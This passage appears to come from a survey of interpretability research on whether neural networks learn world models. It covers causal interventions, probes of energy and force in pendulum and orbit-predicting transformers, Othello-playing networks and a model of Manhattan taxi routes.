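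Trained networks tend to spread each variable over many units. Researchers therefore first train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, with some assigned to $B_1$ and others to $B_2$. They make the swap in this list and then convert it back into activations. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the picture task, rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal the algorithm.

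Two algorithms can give the same outputs on every normal input but respond differently to a swap. A swap can therefore, in principle, distinguish a network that applies the law of cooling from one that has learned a table of typical temperature drops.

### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

The alignment map can also do too much of the work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map's complexity, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

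- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all possible texts do.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Most of these are plausible for language models. The result depends heavily on the second. Since the activations identify the input exactly, a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table, in which each combination of swapped inputs leads to activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The match is then very weak evidence about how the network normally reaches its answers.

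The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. On a version of the picture task, linear maps gave a much worse match in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones, while flexible maps gave a nearly perfect match in all three. Flexible maps even scored above 80% on a network with random parameters. The researchers then tested language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. They got a nearly perfect match between a simple algorithm and untrained models. An untrained model has no method for choosing the name, so the method must have come from the map.

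Sutter and colleagues discuss several remedies, none of them complete. Researchers can allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and some evidence suggests that they don't always. They can report both how well a map matched and how complex it had to be. In the name experiment, simpler maps came to work as the language model trained, as we would expect if the model was really learning the algorithm. Researchers can also test the map on new kinds of input. When the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data, the map no longer matched the model.

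Geiger and colleagues prefer this last remedy. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is contrived, but argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. An algorithm that describes a network only on the examples used to find it explains very little. If a child solves the picture task by comparing pairs, for example, she should still be able to solve it when arrows replace the faces.

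Linear maps can also make a model appear to follow a rule that it doesn't. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Pythia-1B for a rule that English doesn't have, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). The model doesn't follow this rule, but its activations contain one direction that separates men from women and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map can combine the two so that swapping a man for a woman changes the verb, and the rule appears to pass the test. The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature.

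A more worrying case involved carrying in addition, a rule that a model might well use. When Llama-3.1-8B added 27 and 64, a swap meant to remove the carried one changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the rule predicts. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this isn't proof, but those dimensions probably played little part in normal addition. A swap therefore needs to have the predicted effect to show that a model uses a rule, but that effect isn't enough on its own.

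### Does the network reason with energy?

Suppose a language model reads about a pendulum, and a linear probe recovers the pendulum's energy from its activations. This is a realistic case, since *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports features that correlate with energy inside language models as they forecast physical systems. For a weight of mass $m$ on a string of length $L$, moving at speed $v$ with the string at an angle $\theta$ from vertical, the energy is

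$$E=\tfrac12 mv^2+mgL(1-\cos\theta)$$

With no friction, a pendulum's total energy stays the same throughout the swing. A one-kilogram weight on a one-metre string, released at 30°, has 1.3 joules. At the bottom, all of this is energy of motion, so the weight is moving at 1.6 metres per second.

Liao and Cao (2026) show in *The Objective Decides* that a successful probe can be misleading. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next angle and speed from its current ones. A linear probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00. But when they swapped in the energy from another pendulum, the change in the network's prediction had essentially no correlation with the change in energy (−0.01). Swapping up to 16 directions at once made no difference. Predicting the next angle and speed doesn't require the energy, because the current angle and speed determine them.

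Liao and Cao then kept the network fixed and trained a new output on its activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, and the correlation was 0.97. They conclude that the training objective decides whether a network uses energy. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a new output can use energy when its task depends on energy, since the original network still didn't use it. The network was also not a language model, and it received the pendulum's exact angle and speed, which a story rarely gives.

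Before anyone says that a language model reasons with the energy of a pendulum, it should pass the following tests:

- A simple decoder. A linear probe should recover the energy for pendulums and wordings that it has not seen, and should fail when the researchers shuffle the energies among the texts.
- Controls against the raw input. The same probe should do much worse on the words and numbers in the text, and on the activations of an untrained network. Energy is not a linear function of angle and speed, but a large random network can mix its inputs in so many ways that a linear probe may still find it.
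- Interventions with the predicted effect. If the text describes a release at 30° and the researchers swap in the energy for 60°, the predicted speed at the bottom should rise from 1.6 to 3.1 metres per second. Swaps along random directions should not do this, and removing the energy direction should make the model worse at such questions.
- Reuse across tasks. The same swap should also change whether the model expects the weight to ring a bell 30 centimetres above its lowest point, because the maximum height rises from 13 to 50 centimetres. (An inductive bias probe tests for reuse differently, by checking what a network learns most readily from a little new data.)
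- Comparison with a coarser rival description. The model might represent only "gentle swing" and "big swing", which could be enough to explain the probe's accuracy.

The last test is easy to overlook because a probe can fail it and still score well. Suppose half the texts describe gentle swings, with energies spread evenly between 1 and 2 joules, and half describe big ones, between 8 and 9. A probe that identifies only a swing's group, and guesses that group's average energy, gets an R² of 0.99. Barenholtz found the same problem with places. A place's country alone predicted its latitude with an R² of 0.96, higher than the probe on Llama-2-7B achieved. Within countries, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitudes.

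To rule out the coarse description, the researchers should vary the energy within a group. If they change the energy of a gentle swing from 1.1 to 1.9 joules, a model that uses energy should raise its predicted speed at the bottom from 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second, while a model that represents the swing only as "gentle" should not change its prediction. They should also rule out equally detailed alternatives, such as the starting angle. If every text describes a one-kilogram weight released from rest on a one-metre string, the energy always rises with the starting angle, so no probe can distinguish the two. Doubling the mass separates them because it doubles the energy without changing the angle or the speed at the bottom. Starting the pendulum with a push from its lowest point also separates them.

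Reuse is the most relevant criterion for deciding between one physics and many partial models. A network might pass every test for pendulums but use an unrelated variable for the mug falling off the table, even though the same law of energy gives the landing speed. That network would have a good partial model of pendulums, local in the sense of Li and colleagues. If inserting its variable for the pendulum's energy while it processed the mug story changed the predicted landing speed by the right amount, that would be evidence of a shared physical variable. Even then, the network might be using a formula rather than rolling out the fall step by step.

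## Experiments on whether networks trained on motion find its laws

It is hard to say what physics a language model should have learned, because nobody knows exactly which physics its training text contained. Training small transformers on simulated motion avoids this problem, because the researchers write the law into the simulator and can look up the true mass, speed and force at any moment. If a network learns to predict the motion almost perfectly, they can check whether it has also learned the law.

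### Two ways to predict a planet

Most of these experiments use planets, which people have predicted successfully in two different ways. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Someone who knows the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and how fast the planet moves along it, can predict the planet's position without knowing why it moves. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force:

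$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Predicting with a force requires only the last two positions. With no force, the planet would repeat its last movement exactly. Gravity adds an acceleration $\vec a$ towards the star, so over a short time step $\Delta t$

$$\vec r_{\text{next}}\approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}}-\vec r_{\text{previous}}+\vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

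Suppose a planet circles its star at a distance of 1, in units where the acceleration there is also 1. In a time step of 0.2 it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Repeating that movement would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

Kepler's and Newton's methods give the same answer for a single planet and star. If a second star passed by, Kepler's ellipse would no longer predict the planet's path, while Newton's force calculation would need only one more term. Kepler's method is a good partial model of orbits, but Newton's is much closer to the physics-level view because the same law also covers tides and falling mugs.

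### Learning something new from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws or only Kepler's. Both sets of laws predict the same positions, so the network's orbit predictions can't settle the question. The researchers therefore gave the network very few examples of a new task and looked at how it filled in the rest. Many answers fit so few examples, so the ones the network gives reveal its inductive bias. They call the test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read the network's activations.

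The simplest version resembles a frog on a row of lily pads, a comparison Vafa makes in MIT's account. The frog calls out "right", "left" or "stay" at each turn, and a network learns to predict the calls. The true state is the pad the frog is on. The researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on 100 sequences of calls with the correct labels. They then have it label new sequences, and repeat the process with 100 different labellings.

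If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end on the third. A network that extrapolates from the pad should always give these two sequences the same label. It should often give a different label to a sequence that ends elsewhere. If $\phi(x)$ is the true state after sequence $x$, and $\hat m(x)$ is the label from the fine-tuned network, the two scores are

$$\text{respects state}=P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

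$$\text{distinguishes state}=1-P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Both scores matter, because a network that labels everything 0 would get a perfect score on the first and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A planet's state is a set of continuous quantities (its position and velocity relative to the star, and the two masses), so the researchers measure similarity instead. For each pair of inputs they calculate

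$$I(x,x')=-\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat m(x)-\hat m(x'))^2\big]$$

averaged over many small fine-tuning tasks. This is close to zero when the network keeps giving the two inputs similar answers. They compare it with the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. If the network extrapolates from Newton's variables, the two should agree.

### Good orbits and bad forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the bodies in a simulated solar system would be next. The training data covered 10 million systems, each with up to ten planets, and came to 20 billion tokens. The researchers recorded the positions of the planets and the star either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated the bins as tokens.

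The network predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which the planet stays where it is when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

The network did badly on the inductive bias probe. After fine-tuning on 100 small tasks whose answers were weighted sums of the state variables, it gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

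Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the network could predict force. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and had it predict the force at the rest. The true forces all point toward the Sun, but many of the network's predictions did not. An oracle that used the two labelled points with the most similar states did well, so the labels were enough for a learner that had the right variables.

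In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force across about 10,000 systems. Then they ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions:

| Sample | Recovered formula for $F$, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
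| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them don't contain the distance. The same search recovered the correct law all five times from the oracle's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but their test does not show this. The force predictions more likely followed no simple law at all. The five samples were selected at random from one test set, so there is no reason for a different law to hold in each, and symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not there is a law to find.

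The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses. A light planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network could not infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. It did no better, and this time the formula was $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$. Missing masses don't explain the directions of the arrows in the solar system test either, since a planet's mass doesn't affect the direction of the force.

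### Lily pads and Othello

The frog experiments show the same gap between prediction and extrapolation in a much simpler world. With two pads, the networks had a strong bias towards the true state, but it weakened as the researchers added pads. With five pads, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from one token to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

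Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. After the transformer was trained on 20 million games, its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure the trained model was worse.

Another of the paper's results, however, shows that training taught the network a lot about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both transformers to identify which colour had more discs on the board, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The probe used only 100 examples of random labels, and a network can do badly on it and still have knowledge that helps with more natural tasks. Across the five kinds of trained network, though, those with better probe scores tended to do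 better on tasks like the disc count.

Networks were also more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right. Next-token training directly rewards predicting legal moves, while differences between boards that matter only for later moves affect the loss less often.

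### Three changes to the orbit experiment

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network's design and training for the cause of the failure and identified three problems.

The first was the tokens. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any two words, so the network has to learn from data that they are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had only partly done so. A linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its token with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that can't measure distances accurately has little chance of finding an inverse-square law. In a simpler experiment with waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

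$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

This made the second problem worse. Small errors built up as the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the star or flew off. Adding random noise to the input positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted better than the networks that used tokens.

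But it still didn't represent forces precisely. When the network could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. It had apparently learned to predict orbits as Kepler did, from the shape of the ellipse. When Liu and colleagues limited it to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's method requires, the results reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

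In this experiment, shortening the network's context made it more Newtonian but less accurate. Fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out their errors, which calculating a force from two points doesn't do.

The probe results fit a network that computes forces, but they don't establish that it does. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives

$$\vec a\approx\frac{\vec r_{\text{next}}-2\,\vec r_{\text{now}}+\vec r_{\text{previous}}}{\Delta t^2}$$

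so the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three positions. If a network keeps its two inputs and has worked out the next position by any method, a linear probe can get most of the way to the direction and size of each component by itself. This doesn't explain why a probe could also recover the total strength of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. But every star in these data had the same mass, so the strength depended only on the distance, and the experiment could not show whether the network had learned how mass affects gravity.

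Similar changes have also helped in other simulated worlds. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) describes networks learning the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. Storing each situation together with the one that followed it raised a transformer's score from 25.8% to 99.9%. The unmodified transformer had all the evidence it needed in its context but had not learned to use it.

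### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original network had learned a good deal about forces and that fine-tuning destroyed that knowledge. Fine-tuning adjusts every parameter to suit the new task, so a test that relies on it may change what the test is supposed to measure.

They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to one of its later layers. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The same kind of probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to decode. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had made speed and distance harder to decode from the network, but not mass.

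Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of our Sun. This is a fair criticism of the solar system test, but it applies less well to the larger test, in which Vafa and colleagues drew star masses between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's and still recovered no sensible law.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. Linear probes found almost no information about the supernova's energy in these networks, but full fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71, presumably because the networks learned about the energy in the process.

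The two findings can both be true because the groups partly measured different things. Internò and colleagues show that information about force was available in the network, while Vafa and colleagues show that the network didn't use it well when it had to learn something new. Even the better result falls short of a law, since the probe's estimates were off by about 25% on average and the formula that symbolic regression found for them contained $1/r^2$ plus a leftover term.

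More recently, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept tokens and next-token prediction but trained a transformer to report each planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Angular momentum combines a planet's mass, its distance from the star and its sideways speed, and it stays constant throughout an orbit. The network didn't use the extra output when it generated orbits, but its average squared error still fell from 0.86 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–Sun distances) across five training runs, with an improvement in each one. Conservation may not be the reason, since a version trained on a quantity that isn't conserved did worse than the angular-momentum version in only three of the five runs.

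More accurate forecasts also did not reliably follow physical laws more closely. In the main comparison, angular momentum drifted more in the predictions of the network with the most accurate positions than in those of a simpler network. Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned their networks on 25 true forces per orbit and compared the predicted force directions with the correct ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation on average, the plain network scored 0.34 and the best version 0.54. If every predicted direction were off by the same angle, these scores would mean errors of about 70 and 57 degrees. The objection to fine-tuning also applies here, and this comparison used only one training run of each network.

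### A spring and its solution

The evidence for forces in these orbit networks comes mainly from probes. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) had already gone further with a simpler system by changing a network's activations. They trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position $x$ and velocity $v$ of a weight on a spring (a harmonic oscillator) from the earlier ones. The stiffness of the spring and the time between observations varied from one series to the next, so a network had to work out both from the data.

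Kantamneni and colleagues considered three ways to make the prediction. One extrapolates from the rates of change at several earlier points. Another adds up a series of ever smaller corrections and stops after a few terms. The third, the matrix exponential, goes from one observation to the next in a single exact step. Without friction, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{n+1}\\ v_{n+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega\Delta t & \frac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t\\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_n\\ v_n\end{pmatrix}$$

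where $\omega$ measures how fast the spring oscillates. If $\omega$ is 2, the time step is 0.5, and the weight starts at rest at position 1, the matrix gives a position of 0.54 and a velocity of −1.68. The series, stopped after its second correction, gives 0.50 and −2.00.

Each method needs its own table of numbers as an intermediate result. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for each table in four ways:

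- They fitted a probe to see whether it could recover the table from the activations.
- They checked whether networks in which the table was easier to decode also predicted better.
- They measured how much of the variation in the activations the table could explain.
- They rebuilt the activations from the table alone, put them back into the network and let it finish its prediction.

The matrix exponential did best on all four. It explained up to 78% of the variation in the activations, compared with 53% and 42% for the other methods. When the researchers replaced the activations with ones rebuilt from the matrix, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other methods. When they rebuilt the activations for a different time step, the predictions shifted to match.

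Beating a guess is a weak test, and the network may have used other methods too. The result was also much weaker with friction, where the matrix explained at most 16% of the variation. Kantamneni and colleagues warn against generalising from the frictionless case.

If they are right about that case, the networks had learned the solution to Newton's equation for a spring without necessarily representing the force. The matrix is an exact but partial model in physical variables. It works for springs, and for pendulums with small swings, but it can't predict a planet's motion.

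Liao and Cao also used swaps on orbits, but to test for energy rather than force. In a network that predicted motion under inverse-square gravity, a linear probe recovered the energy with an R² of 0.80, but swapping in another orbit's energy had no consistent effect on the next prediction. The network is more likely to use force, because the next position depends on it directly. A natural next experiment would be to swap forces in a network like the one Liu and colleagues limited to two positions.

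### Does prediction lead to the law?

These results have two possible interpretations. One is that a network trained to predict motion accurately doesn't learn the underlying laws and relies on curves and heuristics instead. The other is that such training does produce the laws once the network has suitable inputs and constraints.

The orbit data support the first reading less than they seem to. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. Kepler's method was therefore exact for all the training data, and learning about forces could not have lowered the loss further. Real planets do disturb one another. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by using Newton's law to work out where an unseen planet had to be. A network trained on systems with strong disturbances of this kind would benefit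 much more from learning about forces.

The second reading also has a weakness, because limiting the network to the last two positions relies on physics, even though it sounds like a general principle. Liu and colleagues chose two because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The limit also made the predictions worse, so training for accuracy alone would not have led to it.

Both sets of results make sense if a network learns a law when the law is the easiest way to predict its data. This explanation counts against the idea that better prediction leads networks to learn physics in general, but they could still learn it where it helps them predict the data and no simpler pattern works as well.

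### From coordinates to text

Newton's law of gravity appears in a language model's training text, so the model doesn't have to discover it from a list of positions. A small transformer's failure to find the law is therefore little evidence that a language model lacks it. The text also includes terms for quantities that positions leave implicit, such as force and angular momentum. In that respect, a language model's training is more like the version of the experiment in which Christou and colleagues gave extra help.

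However, a model that has learned a law in words may not apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. They told the models that the planet orbited a sun at the origin, but called the forces only "outcomes", and asked them to predict the other 440 forces.

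Predicting the outcome is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. In the example prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.00002908. Its squared distance from the origin, $r^2$, is about 728, and multiplying that by the outcome gives 0.0212. Another labelled point gives the same product, as it should if the outcome is proportional to $1/r^2$. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0000323.

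Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them, though all three models could have stated the law if asked. The test used only five solar systems, and far stronger models have appeared since, so it provides little evidence of what current systems can do.

Two of the causes that Liu and colleagues identified also exist in language models. They read numbers as tokens, so they must learn which numbers are close together. They also have very long contexts, which make it easier to continue a pattern than to calculate the next value from the current state. If a story contains a table of a comet's positions, a language model may fill in the next ones by extending the curve, even though it could explain the comet's motion correctly in the next paragraph.

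## Experiments with games and street maps

A board game or a street map has a limited number of states, and a short program can list every legal move in each one. Researchers can therefore test whether a network's model covers every state and whether it gives the same answer when different moves or routes lead to the same state, which is hard to do with planets or prose. These experiments can show how a network trained only to predict the next move keeps track of a situation and how widely it applies the rules, but they can't show that it has learned physics, because games and maps contain no masses or speeds.

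### A board inside the network

In Othello, one player has black discs and the other has white. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves and written as lists of squares. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. In new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network on data that excluded all games beginning with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was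 0.02%.

They then fitted probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. A probe that was itself a small neural network got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe's own capacity didn't fully explain its accuracy. The researchers changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 for the original predictions. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

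The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to as much as 99.6%. Othello has the same rules for both players, so a network that uses these labels needs only one set of rules. The researchers could now edit the network's representation of the board simply by adding a vector to its activations.

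The same thing could happen in a search for physical variables. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance, which fits Newton's law at least as naturally as the distance itself. If a linear probe fails to find a mug's height in a language model, the model may still represent the height in another form.

### A correct board from narrow rules

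The networks must work out the board largely in parallel, from the whole list of moves, rather than by playing through the game one move at a time, which would be a rollout. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need about 60 layers for a rollout, one for each move, and this one has eight. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could recover the board even from a network with a single layer.

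In 2024, researchers traced the calculations inside the eight-layer network and found that it relied on many narrow rules. For example, if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, a neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. For instance, the player can move to C1 if it is empty, D2 has an opponent's disc and E3 has one of the player's own.

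Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules by trying to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). Replacing rule-based neurons with their trees did little damage to the network's predictions, while removing the neurons did a lot.

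The researchers also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different pattern did. The rules clearly affect the network's predictions, but in most positions it had other ways to find the move. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often identified all the legal moves before it had worked out the full board. This may be because most empty squares are legal by then, so a simpler rule is enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

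The Othello network can compute a correct board piece by piece, just as a chip can add numbers using many small switches, none of which can add. A probe shows what a network has computed by a certain layer, but not how. The Othello network also has to check all the squares at once, so it needs a separate copy of each check for each part of the board. Hundreds of narrow rules could therefore be one general rule written out many times.

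But the network has to learn each copy from games in which that copy matters. A person who understands trapping can apply it in a corner after seeing it once in the centre, while a network could have a good rule for the centre and a poor one for the corner. The Othello network has a world model, because it tracks the board and uses it to predict moves, but it builds that model largely out of heuristics. Finding many narrow rules inside a language model therefore wouldn't rule out a world model, and finding an accurate representation of a state wouldn't show that the language model had learned a general law.

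### Two histories, one state

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a model's legal next moves are weak evidence that it has a good world model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves more than 99% of the time, even though it represents nothing about the board.

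Their tests apply to any world that is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which each legal move leads from the current state to exactly one next state. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. (Causal states are defined similarly, but by the probabilities of continuations rather than only by which are possible.) So if two histories lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, but it may be several moves long.

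A two-column version of the disc game shows how the tests work. Each column, left (L) and right (R), has room for two discs. The histories L and R lead to different states, but both columns are still open, so the next move can't distinguish them. The continuations LL, LRL and RLL distinguish them at their last move, which is legal after R but overfills the left column after L.

Suppose a network has learned only to avoid a column that has just taken two discs in a row. After L, it correctly rejects LL but wrongly accepts LRL and RLL. It finds one of the three distinguishing continuations, so its distinction recall is 1/3. The histories LR and RL lead to the same state, with one disc in each column. The network rejects RR after LR but accepts it after RL, so it fails the compression test, which requires it to treat the two histories alike. The network would still get the next move right after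 all four histories.

### Directions around Manhattan

The researchers applied these tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. Each route gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "N" and "SW". Some transformers trained on the shortest routes, and others on routes with random turns.

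The compression test used pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. For each pair, the researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after one of the routes. The pair failed if any continuation included a turn that the network gave a probability below 1% after the other route. The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

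| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
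| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time, but when 1% of turns were replaced, 31% of its routes failed. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and at that length only about a third of routes would have a turn replaced. One unexpected turn was therefore probably enough to make most of the affected routes fail.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route included an impossible turn. The resulting map included flyovers across other streets and streets that ran in impossible directions. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the map came out much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain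 the false streets in the network's map.

Training data also made a big difference in Othello. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the first network still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, while the second completed only 5%. But the network trained on random games did poorly on the inductive bias probe, so passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a network will use the board when it learns something new.

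### A good map and a lost driver

The strange map of Manhattan may result more from how the network tracks its location than from what it knows about the streets. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network that had produced the map. They could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they inserted the representation of an intersection into the activations and gave the network a turn to make, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets.

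The network also used this map. In 200 tests, the researchers changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the turn that led from there to the destination 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections. A separate part of the activations encoded the direction to the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

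Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the mistakes to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the signal for another intersection can exceed it, and the network predicts a turn that would be legal there. This happened mostly on long journeys, when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

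These results also expose a weakness in the compression test. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and could decode the correct shared intersection from both routes in every pair. The network made its mistakes later, while following the continuation. A low score can therefore mean that the network has an inaccurate map, or that it has an accurate map but loses track of its position.

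The original criticism still looks right for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in its activations.

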